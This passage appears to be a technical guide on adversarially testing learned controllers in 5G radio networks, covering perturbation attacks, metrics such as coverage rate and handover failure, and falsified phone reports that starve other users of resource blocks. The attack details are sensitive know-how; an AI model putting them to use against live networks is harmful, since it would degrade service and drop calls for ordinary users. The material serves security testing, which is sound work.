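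The four-input example shows why one change can work on many inputs. The model is linear and its weights are fixed, so the most damaging direction is the same for every input. A neural network is only roughly linear, so that direction varies between inputs and the universal perturbation u is a compromise. When Gajjar and colleagues tested the interference detector, a universal perturbation did less damage than one computed for each input, for every surrogate and every value of ε they tried.

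The advantage of a universal perturbation is speed. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, attacked trained players of three Atari video games. They recorded one game, kept the moments when the choice of action mattered most, and computed a universal perturbation from them. Applying it took 0.027 milliseconds per input, compared with about 1.8 milliseconds for earlier attacks. In some cases the players lost their entire score even at ε = 0.01.

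Gajjar and colleagues measured how delay affects an attack on an xApp. Computing one FGSM perturbation took 1.4 seconds when the surrogate was MobileNetV2, a compact image-recognition network, so 64.5 percent of the inputs went unaltered. With the larger DenseNet121, it took 4 seconds, and 87.5 percent went unaltered. These shares are consistent with a new input arriving about every half second, since the attacker could then alter only one of the eight inputs that arrive in 4 seconds. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because it is computed before the attack begins.

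An operator shouldn't treat 1.4 seconds as a safety margin, because the figure depends on the surrogate, the software and the processor. Tekgul and Marchal report 1.8 milliseconds for earlier attacks on game-playing networks, which is almost 800 times shorter. A tester should time the attack on the kind of hardware the attacker in the threat model could use.

Time matters less for rApps. Gajjar and colleagues needed 29.75 minutes to compute PGD perturbations for 500 inputs of a power-saving rApp, or about 3.6 seconds each. If the rApp receives new data every 15 minutes, an attacker could prepare about 250 perturbations per cycle, which is enough for a town but not for a network of thousands of cells.

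### Choosing a harmful target

The formulas for FGSM and PGD require a correct answer y, but a reinforcement-learning controller has none, since nobody has labelled the right cell for every phone. A tester can instead use the controller's decision on the unaltered input as y and count the attack as successful if the decision changes. Balakrishnan and colleagues object that changing the decision may cause little harm, because a phone's second-best cell may serve it almost as well.

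They instead steered as many phones as possible to the same large cell, so that its users would have to share its capacity while other cells stood underused. Their xApp calculates a score Q for each of the K connections it could make and chooses the highest. Choosing the highest score is an abrupt step without a useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation, the softmax function:

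p(T) = exp(Q_T) / Σₖ exp(Q_k)

T is a connection to the cell that the attacker wants to overload. PGD searches for the permitted RSRP values that maximize log p(T). The same formula works for other targets, such as the connection with the lowest score.

The worst action at one moment may not lead to the worst result over time. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), perturbations compound over a sequence of decisions, unlike in ordinary classification. The harm can therefore continue after the readings are accurate again.

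*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with an agent moving on a grid. The routes to the reward and to the penalty pass through the same square, leave it in the same direction and separate only later. An attack that changes the agent's action at every step pushes it off the shared route, so it never reaches the penalty. In a network, the most damaging sequence of actions might begin with an ordinary handover.

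Their solution has two stages. The tester first trains a deceptive policy, π⁻, whose goal is to earn as little reward as possible. At each step, the tester then looks for a perturbation δ that makes the victim act like this policy, by minimising

D(π(·|s + δ) ‖ π⁻(·|s))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a simulated four-legged robot, the average reward was 5,861 without an attack and 5,528 under random noise. It fell to 1,648 when the attack simply made the robot's actions as different as possible, and to −841 with the two-stage method.

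To apply this to a handover controller, a tester could train the deceptive policy to minimise the coverage rate. This requires a simulator that behaves like the network, which the tester has but many attackers would not. The test may therefore show a larger drop in coverage than those attackers could cause.

### The state-adversarial decision process

The formal name for reinforcement learning's cycle of states, actions and rewards is a Markov decision process. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, extended this to the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which consists of

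(S, A, B, R, p, γ)

S is the set of states, A the set of actions, R the reward and γ the weight on later rewards. p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The added element, B(s), is the set of false observations that the adversary may present when the true state is s. The controller chooses its action based on the false observation, but the next state depends on the true state.

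Suppose a phone receives cell A at −92 dBm and cell B at −96 dBm. With a budget of 3 dB, an attacker can make the controller read −95 for A and −93 for B. The controller then moves the phone to B, where its data rate depends on the real −96 dBm. The simulator therefore has to keep two sets of values: the altered ones for the controller to read and the real ones for calculating the effect on users.

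For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value of a state is

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a)[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The false observation ŝ appears only in the policy, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state s. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying this equation repeatedly leads to the exact worst case. This is practical when there are few states, but for a controller with hundreds of continuous inputs, the tester has to approximate the minimum with a search such as PGD.

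*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing this process with a robust Markov decision process, in which the adversary changes the transition probabilities. A false RSRP value in the RIC's database fits the state-adversarial version, because the radio link stays the same. A transmitter near the phone may not. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the attack on the reference signals does not affect the data channels, but a real transmission could interfere with both. If it does, the simulator also has to lower the phone's actual data rate.

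### Tests that are too weak

Zhang and colleagues attacked three simulated walking robots in several ways, with the same budget for every attack on a given robot. The table gives the average reward over 50 runs.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Lower the value estimate left over from training | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
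| Make the action as different as possible | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Learn a new value estimate and lower it | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Combine the last two | 734 | 927 | 884 |

On Walker2d, random noise and two of the deliberate attacks lowered the reward by less than 4 percent. Another attack lowered it by 80 percent, which a tester who tried only the first three would have missed. The attack based on the old value estimate depends on that estimate's accuracy, so its failure is weak evidence that the policy is robust.

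More computation doesn't always make an attack stronger. When Qiaoben and colleagues ran their two-stage attack on one agent playing the Atari game BeamRider, ten steps of PGD reduced the score to 6.6, while a single FGSM step left it at 308. For a different agent playing Q*bert, the single FGSM step did more damage, leaving the score at 47, compared with 301 after PGD. The sensible procedure is to run several attacks and report the worst result for each test condition.

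A search can also get stuck near its starting point. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from random restarts, which repeat the search from other points near the original input. If the controller has a defence, the search must take that defence into account, which makes it an adaptive attack.

Comparisons between controllers can be unfair for the same reason. Balakrishnan and colleagues attacked their learned xApp with PGD but tested the strongest-signal rule only with random noise. They therefore did not measure how the rule performs under deliberate changes.

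### Tests that are unrealistically strong

A test can exaggerate the danger by giving the attacker abilities that the threat model rules out:

- Changing values that never leave the base station. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) studies a controller whose inputs include the number of free resource blocks and the priority of each service. The base station keeps these values internally, so an attacker with only a transmitter cannot alter them directly.
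- Rewriting the past. Some controllers read a series of measurements, and Tekgul and Marchal point out that earlier ones may already be in memory when the attack starts. The power-saving rApp reads the last 12. If they arrive every 15 minutes, an attacker who can change only new readings needs 2 hours and 45 minutes to replace them all.
- Editing calculated features separately. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided this in their over-the-air test by changing the RSRP values and passing them through the xApp's normal processing, so that every feature built from a reading changed with it.
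- Using values that a report cannot contain. Phones report RSRP in steps of 1 dB, so a change of 0.4 dB may disappear when the phone rounds the result. The tester should round each altered reading and run the controller again before counting a success.

Finally, the budget may be so large that no controller could pass. If two cells differ by 4 dB and the attacker can change each reading by 2 dB, the attacker can make the two readings equal. A controller that sees only those readings then cannot tell which cell is better.

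## Measuring the harm to users

A successful search shows that a perturbation can change the controller's decisions. The share of decisions that change and the drop in the model's accuracy are both easy to calculate, but they count every mistake equally. Moving a phone to its second-best cell may be harmless, but moving it to a crowded cell, or leaving it on one whose signal a building is about to block, can cut off a call.

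Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, tested an xApp that detects interference. If the model finds none, the phone sends at the highest modulation and coding setting. If it finds interference, the base station adapts the setting to the channel. Accuracy gives false alarms and missed jammers equal weight, but a missed jammer causes a burst of errors, while a false alarm should do little harm because adaptation on a clean link soon reaches a high setting anyway.

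Accuracy also doesn't account for how long an attack takes. In the same experiment, FGSM reduced throughput slightly more than five-step PGD. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to the extra time PGD needed to alter the newest data.

### From a wrong decision to a bad connection

| Wrong decision | Effect on the radio link | What the user may notice | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many phones sent to one cell | Fewer resource blocks for each | Slow downloads, blurry video | Coverage rate |
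| Modulation and coding set too high | More blocks fail and need repeating | Lag in games, choppy speech | Block error rate, packet delay |
| Handover ordered too late | The old cell fades before the phone leaves it | Silence, perhaps a dropped call | Handover failure, radio link failure |
| Phone moved back and forth between cells | A short interruption each time | Stutter | Ping-pong rate, time of stay |
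| Cell switched off or beam turned away | No usable signal in part of the area | No service in that spot | Share of locations without a usable signal |

Whether users notice a fault depends on the application they are using. A video player with 30 seconds of video in its buffer keeps playing through a two-second interruption, but a phone call goes silent. A test that simulates only large downloads will miss most problems with delay, so the traffic should also include calls and other applications that are sensitive to delay.

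### Throughput and the coverage rate

Throughput is the amount of data that arrives correctly per second, not counting repeats. A simulator can record it for each device, each cell or the whole network. The coverage rate is the 5th percentile of throughput across devices, the rate that 95 percent of them reach or exceed. Despite its name, it does not measure how much territory has a signal.

Suppose a cell delivers 300 Mbit/s and shares it equally among 10 devices, so each gets 30 Mbit/s. An attacker steers more phones to the cell until it serves 25. Each device now gets 12 Mbit/s, while the cell still delivers 300. If the 15 extra phones came from a second 300 Mbit/s cell that used to serve 20, the five phones left there go from 15 to 60 Mbit/s each. The two cells together deliver 600 Mbit/s before and after the attack, and the mean stays at 20 Mbit/s per device. Only the coverage rate reveals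 the problem, falling from 15 to 12. (The example assumes that every phone has an equally good link to both cells and always has data waiting.)

Balakrishnan and colleagues saw this pattern in their simulation, where the attack lowered the coverage rate but not the network's total capacity. They note that this makes the fault hard to diagnose. When they added random noise to the readings used by the strongest-signal rule, its coverage rate rose but total capacity fell, because a more random assignment spreads phones more evenly but gives many of them a weaker link. A test should therefore report both coverage rate and total capacity.

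In a simulation with 50 devices, the coverage rate depends on the two or three worst-served, so a single run can give a misleading value. Users may also not notice a fall from 15 to 12 Mbit/s, since 12 is enough for high-definition video. It helps to also count the devices that fall below the rate their application needs.

### Block errors and packet delay

The receiver confirms each data block or reports that it arrived with errors, and the base station can calculate the block error rate from these replies. Papers should state whether they count blocks that fail on the first attempt or only those that still fail after all retransmissions, because the two rates can differ greatly.

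If attempts fail independently and the base station allows four, the chance that all four fail is p⁴, where p is the block error rate of one attempt:

- At p = 0.10, it is 0.0001, or 0.01 percent.
- At p = 0.40, it is 0.0256, or 2.56 percent.

When the error rate per attempt, p, quadruples from 10 to 40 percent, the share of blocks lost after four attempts rises by a factor of 256. A phone that receives 200 new blocks a second would lose about five every second instead of one every 50 seconds. The average number of attempts per block, 1 + p + p² + p³, rises from 1.11 to 1.62. At the same modulation and coding, the share of attempts that deliver data drops from 90 to 60 percent, which cuts throughput by a third.

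Real transmission attempts are not independent. Receivers usually keep a failed copy and combine it with the next one, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. A fade that outlasts all four attempts makes them fail together. A higher protocol layer may also resend the lost data, so the user experiences a delay instead of a loss. The running correction in link adaptation also pulls the error rate back towards its target, so a tester should record how long the rate stays high.

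The simulator measures packet delay by recording the time when each packet enters the network and again when it arrives. The 99th percentile is the delay that 99 percent of packets do not exceed. High percentiles matter because a short interruption barely affects the average. A voice call that sends a packet every 20 milliseconds produces 3,000 packets a minute. If the link stalls for one second and then delivers the 50 waiting packets together, the average delay over that minute rises by less than 9 milliseconds and the median does not change. The 99th percentile rises by about 400 milliseconds, far too much for a conversation. Packets that never arrive should count as infinitely late, or a controller that loses its slowest packets would appear to reduce delay.

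The time a control loop takes, from collecting data to sending a decision, does not show how long a user's packet was delayed. Chiejina and colleagues report loop times of 545.7 milliseconds for the version of their xApp that reads images of the radio spectrum and 55.84 milliseconds for the version that reads performance figures.

### When a phone declares the link lost

A phone continuously checks whether it could still decode its cell's control channel, which carries the scheduling instructions. telecomHall's *What is the 10% BLER target in LTE and NR?*, a discussion among radio engineers, gives two thresholds for this check. The phone is "out of sync" when a hypothetical control message would have a block error rate of 10 percent, and "in sync" again at 2 percent. This 10 percent threshold is separate from the usual 10 percent target for data blocks.

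The phone then follows a sequence of counters and timers, which 3GPP's *7 Variables and constants* lists for 5G:

1. After N310 consecutive out-of-sync indications, the phone starts timer T310. If N311 consecutive in-sync indications arrive before it expires, the phone stops the timer.
2. If T310 expires, the phone declares radio link failure. It normally begins to re-establish the connection and starts T311 while it looks for a suitable cell.
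3. Once it has found a cell, it sends a request and starts T301.
4. If T311 or T301 expires, the phone goes idle, which means it no longer has an active connection.

In the 4G simulations that 3GPP specified in 2012, T310 is one second. If a perturbation keeps the bus passenger's phone on the old cell after the bus turns the corner, the bus travels another 10 metres before the timer runs out. The call may survive a radio link failure if the phone quickly finds the next cell. 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0* lists other causes of radio link failure, including failed random access (the procedure a phone uses to contact a cell) and failure of the layer that resends lost data.

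These timers depend on what the phone itself receives, so the simulator should run them on the real radio values, not the altered ones the controller reads.

A coverage hole produces the same timer sequence, but the phone has no suitable cell to find. In a simulator, the tester can place virtual phones on a grid and calculate the share of points where even the best cell is too weak, with and without the attack. The limit could be a signal-to-interference ratio of −8 dB, which the 2012 study used as its out-of-sync threshold.

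### Handover failures and ping-pong

3GPP's *Mobility enhancements in heterogeneous networks* (2012) defines the handover failure rate as failures divided by all attempts, successful or not. In its simulations, a handover fails in any of these cases:

- T310 is running when the handover command arrives, since the phone probably cannot decode it.
- The phone declares radio link failure after the condition for a handover is met but before the command arrives.
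- The new cell's signal quality is below −8 dB at the end of the 40-millisecond changeover.

A real phone starts timer T304 when it receives a handover command and declares a failure if the timer expires before it gains access to the new cell. This definition leaves out commands that never reached the phone, so failure rates from simulations and from phone reports are not directly comparable.

The handover failure rate can fall during an attack even though more handovers fail. If a controller normally orders 100 handovers an hour and 2 fail, the rate is 2 percent. If a perturbation raises the number of handovers to 400 and 4 fail, the rate drops to 1 percent, although users suffer twice as many failures. For larger simulations, 3GPP therefore also counts failures per device per second.

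The cell where a phone tries to reconnect after a failure helps identify the handover mistake. 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0* calls a handover too late if the link fails after a long stay in one cell and the phone reconnects in another. If the failure happens during or shortly after a handover, a return to the old cell means the handover was too early, and an attempt in a third cell means the controller chose the wrong target. A perturbation that hides a neighbouring cell should mostly cause late handovers, while one that exaggerates a neighbour's strength should cause early or misdirected ones. Badly chosen handover settings cause the same failures, so counting them cannot prove that an attack took place.

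A ping-pong is a handover to another cell and back within a minimum time of stay, which the 2012 study recommends setting at one second. The ping-pong rate is the number of ping-pongs divided by the number of successful handovers. An attacker who makes the phone switch every 1.1 seconds would cause no ping-pongs by this definition. The phone would still change cells about 55 times a minute and, at 40 milliseconds per handover, lose 2.2 seconds of service in that minute. The study also recommends collecting the full distribution of stay times, which would reveal this pattern.

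### Dropped calls

Retainability is the standard measure closest to a dropped-call rate. 5G carries traffic in quality-of-service (QoS) flows, such as one for a voice call. 3GPP's *6.5 Retainability KPI* counts the flows that end abnormally while data is still waiting and divides that number by the active session time. Three such endings in 10,000 seconds give a rate of 0.0003 per second.

Someone who hangs up because the sound is bad and redials does not add to this count, since the call ended normally. 3GPP's *A.15 Use case for QoS flow retainability-related KPI* therefore recommends looking at call duration as well. A simulator could include callers who redial after a few seconds of bad sound, but the tester would have to decide how long they tolerate it.

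### The comparisons a test needs

These measures show the harm from an attack only in comparison with other runs, and a sound test needs at least three.

In **clean operation**, the controller runs without any perturbation, with the same device positions, movement, traffic and fading as in the attacked run. Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues matched the starting conditions and movement this way in *Rogue Cell* (2025), for an attack on traffic steering. The tester should repeat each pair of runs with different starting conditions. The same cell served an average of 14.01 devices in one of *Rogue Cell*'s two attack-free scenarios and 6.82 in the other, a larger difference than many attacks would cause.

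A run with random noise shows whether the controller is sensitive to any disturbance or only to a deliberately chosen one. The noise has to affect the same inputs as the attack and have the same size. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of only 0.58ε, while FGSM moves almost every input by the full ε. Moving each input by exactly ε in a random direction gives a fairer comparison. If such noise does as much harm as the attack, the controller may also struggle with ordinary measurement errors.

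To test the non-learned rule under an equally strong attack, the attacker needs the same access, budget and goal as in the attack on the learned controller, with a search designed for the rule. For the strongest-signal rule, the attacker can raise the target cell's reading and lower all the others by the full budget, as in the earlier handover example. With the 9 dB budget from the cell-assignment experiment, any phone that receives the target cell within 18 dB of its best cell would move to the target cell. The random noise that Balakrishnan and colleagues applied to the rule was much milder.

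If the attack degrades the rule as much as the learned controller, replacing the model will not help and the operator has to protect the measurements. Percentage losses alone can also mislead. Without an attack, the learned controller of Balakrishnan and colleagues had a 54 percent higher coverage rate than the rule, so after a 13 percent loss its rate was still about 34 percent higher than that of the unattacked rule. A report should give the actual rates for both controllers in every condition.

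Chiejina and colleagues kept the same jammer present while comparing normal operation, attacks and a defended model, which separates the harm caused by the wrong decision from the harm caused by the jammer. A comparison with a base station that always adapts its modulation and coding would also be useful, because an attacker could not mislead it through the interference detector.

### Which harms experiments have measured

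The best direct evidence concerns throughput and block errors. Chiejina and colleagues sent real radio signals between a software-based phone and base station, and found lower uplink throughput and more block errors under attack. The network had only one phone, so the experiment could not show how an attack affects the way phones share a cell. An earlier study, *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), also reported that attacks seriously degraded network performance, but Chiejina and colleagues point out that it used a simulated cellular network.

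Balakrishnan and colleagues' evidence on the coverage rate comes from a simulation that calculated data rates without modelling individual packets. Their result supports claims about unequal sharing, but not about delay or interrupted calls.

Aizikovich and colleagues measured how many devices each cell served and inferred that users would get worse service. The malicious cell's average rose from 4.27 to 10.61 devices during the attack, but the busiest cell's average barely changed, from 14.34 to 14.31. The load also became slightly more even across the six cells. Users may still have had weaker links to the malicious cell, but only measuring their throughput or delay could show this.

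None of these three more detailed experiments reports dropped calls, radio link failures, handover failures or packet delay. The claim that an adversarial perturbation can cut off a call is therefore still mostly a plausible inference from how the timers and handovers work. Testing it takes many calls because drops are rare. Even if none of 300 independent simulated calls drops under attack, the true drop rate could still be as high as 1 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

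## Testing scheduling, transmit power and slice allocation

A learned scheduler usually takes the same kinds of input as the rule it replaces: each device's channel-quality report, the amount of data waiting for it and its recent average rate. Each phone writes its own channel report, so a dishonest phone can falsify it directly. The base station measures waiting downlink data and past rates itself, so the phone can influence those only indirectly, for example by falsely claiming that blocks arrived with errors.

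A phone can win a resource block by sending one false report. In the bus example, the passenger's phone won the block with a ratio of 4. If the phone beside the mast, which has averaged 50 Mbit/s, claims that it could receive 210 Mbit/s, its ratio becomes 4.2 and it gets the block instead. A neural network that has learned to favour good channels will also tend to favour a phone that exaggerates, although the network does not calculate this ratio explicitly. A tester should also attack ordinary schedulers, because they rely on the same reports.

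### False reports to ordinary schedulers

The weakness predates learned schedulers. *Exploiting Opportunistic Scheduling in Cellular Data Networks* (Racic, Ma and colleagues, 2008) simulated 3G cells with 50 users and found that five rogue devices per cell could take up to 90 percent of the time slots. *Exploiting and Defending Opportunistic Scheduling in Cellular Data Networks* (Racic, Ma and colleagues, 2010) analyzed the attack more fully and showed that it soon stalls if the attacker stays in one cell. Every slot the attacker wins raises its own average rate and lowers everyone else's, so it has to claim a better and better channel until it reaches the top of the reporting scale. One attacker won 19 slots in a row, or 38 milliseconds. Five attackers taking turns won 99, but then had to give up at least 2,000 slots to bring their averages down.

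Handover removes this limit, because the new cell typically gives an arriving device a low starting average. One attacker per cell, moving between cells, took 64 to 88 percent of the slots without knowing the other users' channels. Ordinary users' download rates fell from 40–55 to 10–15 kbit/s, and their average packet delay rose from 0.01 to 0.81 seconds. Racic and colleagues proposed that the two cells agree on a suitable starting average at each handover, which removed most of the advantage of moving.

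In *Revisiting security of proportional fair scheduler in wireless cellular networks*, Park, Yi and Kim (2014) objected that earlier simulations had left out the running correction in link adaptation. When a phone exaggerates its channel quality, the base station sends too fast, blocks fail, and the base station lowers its estimate of the channel, which also lowers the phone's priority. In their simulation, two failures lowered the estimate by one level, and raising it again took about 20 successes. With the correction, a single attacker held 6 slots in a row instead of 38, and a group of five held 30 instead of 150. Phones that exaggerated to get more data for themselves had lower throughput than honest phones.

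The correction relies on the phone's messages about which data blocks arrived, and a phone can falsify those too. Park and colleagues found that a phone could still block other phones by reporting the lowest channel quality and falsely reporting that data blocks had failed to arrive. This works because the base station gives retransmissions priority and cannot lower a channel-quality estimate that is already at the minimum.

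Phones also report a rank, the number of parallel data streams their channel can carry. In *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation*, Barker, Boone and colleagues (2026) simulated a phone that reports a rank of 3 when its channel supports 2. The base station sends it more streams than it can separate, and every block fails. The scheduler counts only delivered data in its average, so each failure multiplies the phone's average rate R by 0.95. R falls to 36 percent of its starting value after 20 slots, or 10 milliseconds, and to 0.6 percent after 100 slots. The ratio r/R keeps rising, so the scheduler keeps choosing the phone even though it receives no data.

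In a cell with four phones, the share of downlink slots going to the phone that falsified its channel reports rose from a quarter to 94 or 95 percent. The longest wait of an honest phone averaged 41 to 56 milliseconds, up from about 5 before the attack. A round-robin scheduler, which serves the phones in turn, kept every share at a quarter and the longest wait at 1.5 milliseconds. *Impact of Channel State Misreporting on Multi-user Massive MIMO Scheduling Performance* (2018) points out that round robin ignores channel reports, so a phone gains no blocks by falsifying them. Round robin is also less efficient, because it doesn't favor phones when their channels are good.

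Throughput figures alone would barely show the difference between the two schedulers. For four phones, Jain's fairness index is 1 when all get equal amounts and 0.25 when one gets everything. Under attack, the index for delivered data was about 0.72 with proportional fairness and 0.75 with round robin, because one phone received nothing under either scheduler. The index for resource blocks was 0.28 with proportional fairness and 1 with round robin. A scheduler test should therefore record which phones get the blocks in each slot as well as how much data arrives.

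When the phone overstated its channel quality by 24 to 30 dB instead of overstating its rank, it took 92 to 96 percent of the slots despite the running correction. A difference in schedulers explains the apparent contradiction with Park and colleagues. Park and colleagues used the corrected estimate for r, so failures lowered the phone's priority. Barker and colleagues calculated r from the true channel, so failures lowered only R, which raised the priority. With a link-adaptation method that ignores reported channel quality, the phone's share stayed at 25 percent.

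The simulation gave the whole channel to one phone per slot, did not model retransmission timing, and lasted only 100 milliseconds per run. It contained no learned model, so replacing a neural network with proportional fairness would not necessarily remove the weakness.

### A learned allocator in O-RAN

In 2024, Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues attacked a reinforcement-learning xApp that allocates resource blocks (*Unmasking Vulnerabilities*). The simulated network had 4 base stations, 40 devices and a narrow 3 MHz channel. It divided its capacity into three slices (shares of the network for particular services): broadband, sensors and low-latency traffic such as vehicle communications. The xApp reads the current allocation, channel quality, data rates, transmit power and queue lengths. Its developers trained it on 7 GB of data from 89 hours of experiments on the Colosseum emulator. The experiment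 used 500-millisecond time steps, each about a thousand 5G slots long, so the xApp presumably sets shares and lets the base station choose which device to serve in each slot.

Ergu and colleagues compared FGSM with their own "policy infiltration attack", which works much like PGD but stops once the model's output changes. The attacker has white-box knowledge and a budget of ε = 0.01 under the maximum norm.

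| Measure | No attack | FGSM | Policy infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband data rate, Mbit/s | 3.39 | 3.01 | 2.36 |
| Sensor data rate, Mbit/s | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Low-latency data rate, Mbit/s | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Allocation attempts that succeed | 82.58% | 82.01% | 22.26% |
| Number of successful allocations | 52,511 | 40,834 | 9,473 |
| Average cumulative reward | 55.22 | 42.57 | 9.96 |

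Ergu and colleagues report in their abstract that packet delivery fell by up to 77.74 percent. That figure is the share of attempts that failed under attack (100 minus 22.26), and it does not subtract the failures that occurred without an attack. Delivery actually fell by 60 percentage points, or 73 percent of its original value. The paper also defines packet delivery as the share of block allocations that succeeded, so the figure does not count packets.

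The 40 percent loss of data rate reported in the abstract is for the low-latency slice, where the rates are so small that rounding makes the percentage imprecise. The broadband slice's loss of about 30 percent is more precise. Successful allocations fell by 82 percent, far more than any data rate, so it is unclear how much a user would notice a failed allocation.

Ergu and colleagues suggest that fake phones or jammers could produce the false inputs. Such attackers would rarely know the model's parameters, so the results are better evidence about attacks on a published or leaked model. The perturbation budget has no physical unit, which makes it hard to judge whether a transmitter could produce the perturbation. Ergu and colleagues report no tests with random noise of the same size or with a fixed allocation rule under attack.

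According to *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, Ergu and colleagues extended the attack in 2025 to an allocator for vehicle communications, showing that false observations can mislead it and severely affect data rates, delay and reliability. In the same year, Lacava and colleagues showed that attackers can manipulate reinforcement-learning xApps by poisoning their training data.

### Power allocations that exceed the limit or starve a user

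A base station also has to divide its transmit power among devices. Giving one device more power improves its signal but leaves less for the others and may interfere with them. Calculating the best division can take too long when devices move, so researchers train neural networks to approximate it.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation*, Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021) attacked published networks of this kind. The simulated system has four cells, each with 100 antennas, five devices and a power limit of 500 mW. The network takes the positions of all 20 devices as 40 coordinates and outputs the power for each device in one cell. The attacker shifts every coordinate by up to ε in the direction that raises the cell's total power, and succeeds if the total exceeds 500 mW.

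This can happen because the network learned the limit from examples and has no built-in step that enforces it. Suppose it allocates 120, 110, 100, 90 and 75 mW, a total of 495 mW. If altered positions raise each value by 2 percent, the total becomes 504.9 mW, more than the base station is allowed to transmit.

The experiment used 500 sets of positions for which the networks had originally stayed within the limit. The small network has 6,981 parameters and the large one 202,373. Maximum ratio and M-MMSE are two ways of forming beams, and M-MMSE also suppresses interference.

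| Beamforming | Network | Shift of each device | Over the limit, random shifts | Over the limit, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio | Small | 42 cm | 2% | 46% |
| Maximum ratio | Small | 57 cm | 5% | 67% |
| Maximum ratio | Large | 14 cm | 4% | 47% |
| Maximum ratio | Large | 28 cm | 9% | 85% |
| M-MMSE | Small | 28 cm | 7% | 63% |
| M-MMSE | Large | 28 cm | 8% | 90% |

The comparison between adversarial perturbations and random shifts is fair because both move every coordinate by the same distance. The large network, built for greater accuracy, was more vulnerable to PGD than the small one.

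Attacks without access to the target network were much weaker. Manoj and colleagues computed perturbations on the small network and applied them to the large one. With maximum-ratio beamforming and shifts of 57 cm, 59 percent of the allocations exceeded the limit, compared with 22 percent for random shifts. With M-MMSE, 13 percent exceeded it under PGD and 14 percent under random shifts, so the surrogate gave the attacker no advantage. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (2021), Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues reported success rates of up to 60 percent for white-box universal perturbations and up to 40 percent for black-box ones.

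*Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2022) justifies its small perturbation budget by noting that satellite positioning is typically off by up to a couple of metres, so a base station would not detect a shift of a few centimetres. But if random shifts of 57 cm push 22 percent of allocations over the limit, ordinary positioning errors could cause many failures without any attacker. The attack also assumes access to all 40 coordinates, whereas a phone reporting a false position controls only two.

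The success rate is a poor measure of the harm to users, because it counts a total of 501 mW the same as a total of 900 mW. In the example above, software could bring the total back to 500 mW by multiplying every power by 0.99, with almost no effect on anyone's data rate. A tester should therefore record the size of the excess and the data rates after the base station has applied its limit.

An allocation can also harm users while staying within the power limit. Suppose a phone at the edge of a cell needs 200 mW to receive a signal three times as strong as the noise. The Shannon formula gives a rate of log₂(1 + 3) = 2 bit/s/Hz. If an altered input causes the network to move 150 mW of this power to phones near the mast, the edge phone's rate falls to log₂(1 + 0.75) = 0.81 bit/s/Hz. The total power has not changed, so a check of the power limit would miss the problem.

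*Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning Based Power Control in Wireless Communications* (2021) examines a network that divides downlink power among separate subcarriers, and reports that altered inputs lowered the minimum rate among all users. This result is more informative to a network operator than a count of invalid outputs, because it directly measures service to the worst-off user.

### Slicing and corrupted rewards

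Some attackers cannot alter a controller's inputs but can change the results of its decisions. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, simulated a jammer attacking two radio links. The links choose among four channels, and the jammer can block two at a time. The jammer knows nothing about the links' model and learns from their combined data rate and from listening to the channels. It eventually did almost as much damage as an ideal jammer that always picks the right channels. Retraining the links' controller in response could fail badly.

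Two studies of slicing examine this question. Each slice can have its own guarantee, such as a minimum data rate for video or a maximum delay for machine control. Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, simulated a base station that allocates 11 resource blocks to requests from 30 devices. The controller keeps a table of values Q(s, a), the total reward it expects after taking action a in state s. After each action it updates the table:

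Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the learning rate η (0.1 in this study) sets the size of the correction. The attacker cannot change the state but can jam some of the blocks. Requests that use the jammed blocks fail, so the controller receives no reward for a decision that would otherwise have been good.

Suppose action A normally gives a reward of 3 and action B gives 2, and γ is 0 so that only the immediate reward counts. After four jammed attempts, the table's value for A has fallen from 3 to 3 × 0.9⁴ = 1.97, and the controller switches to B. When the jamming stops, it keeps choosing B until it happens to try A again. One success then raises A's value to 2.07, and the controller returns to A. But if it tries A only once in 100 decisions, it may make about 100 poor decisions first.

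Corrupting a reward is a form of poisoning because it changes the policy itself. If the controller no longer learns, the jamming still destroys transmissions but cannot change later decisions. A false observation, by contrast, leaves the policy intact, so a controller with fixed parameters decides normally again once its readings are accurate.

Shi and colleagues attacked the controller for 10,000 slots and measured how long it took to recover. With up to five blocks jammed, the controller took 2,038 slots to recover from a jammer that used reinforcement learning, 1,365 from one that maximised immediate damage and 1,202 from random jamming. Online learning also helped the network, because the controller learned to avoid the jammer that maximised immediate damage, whose choices were predictable.

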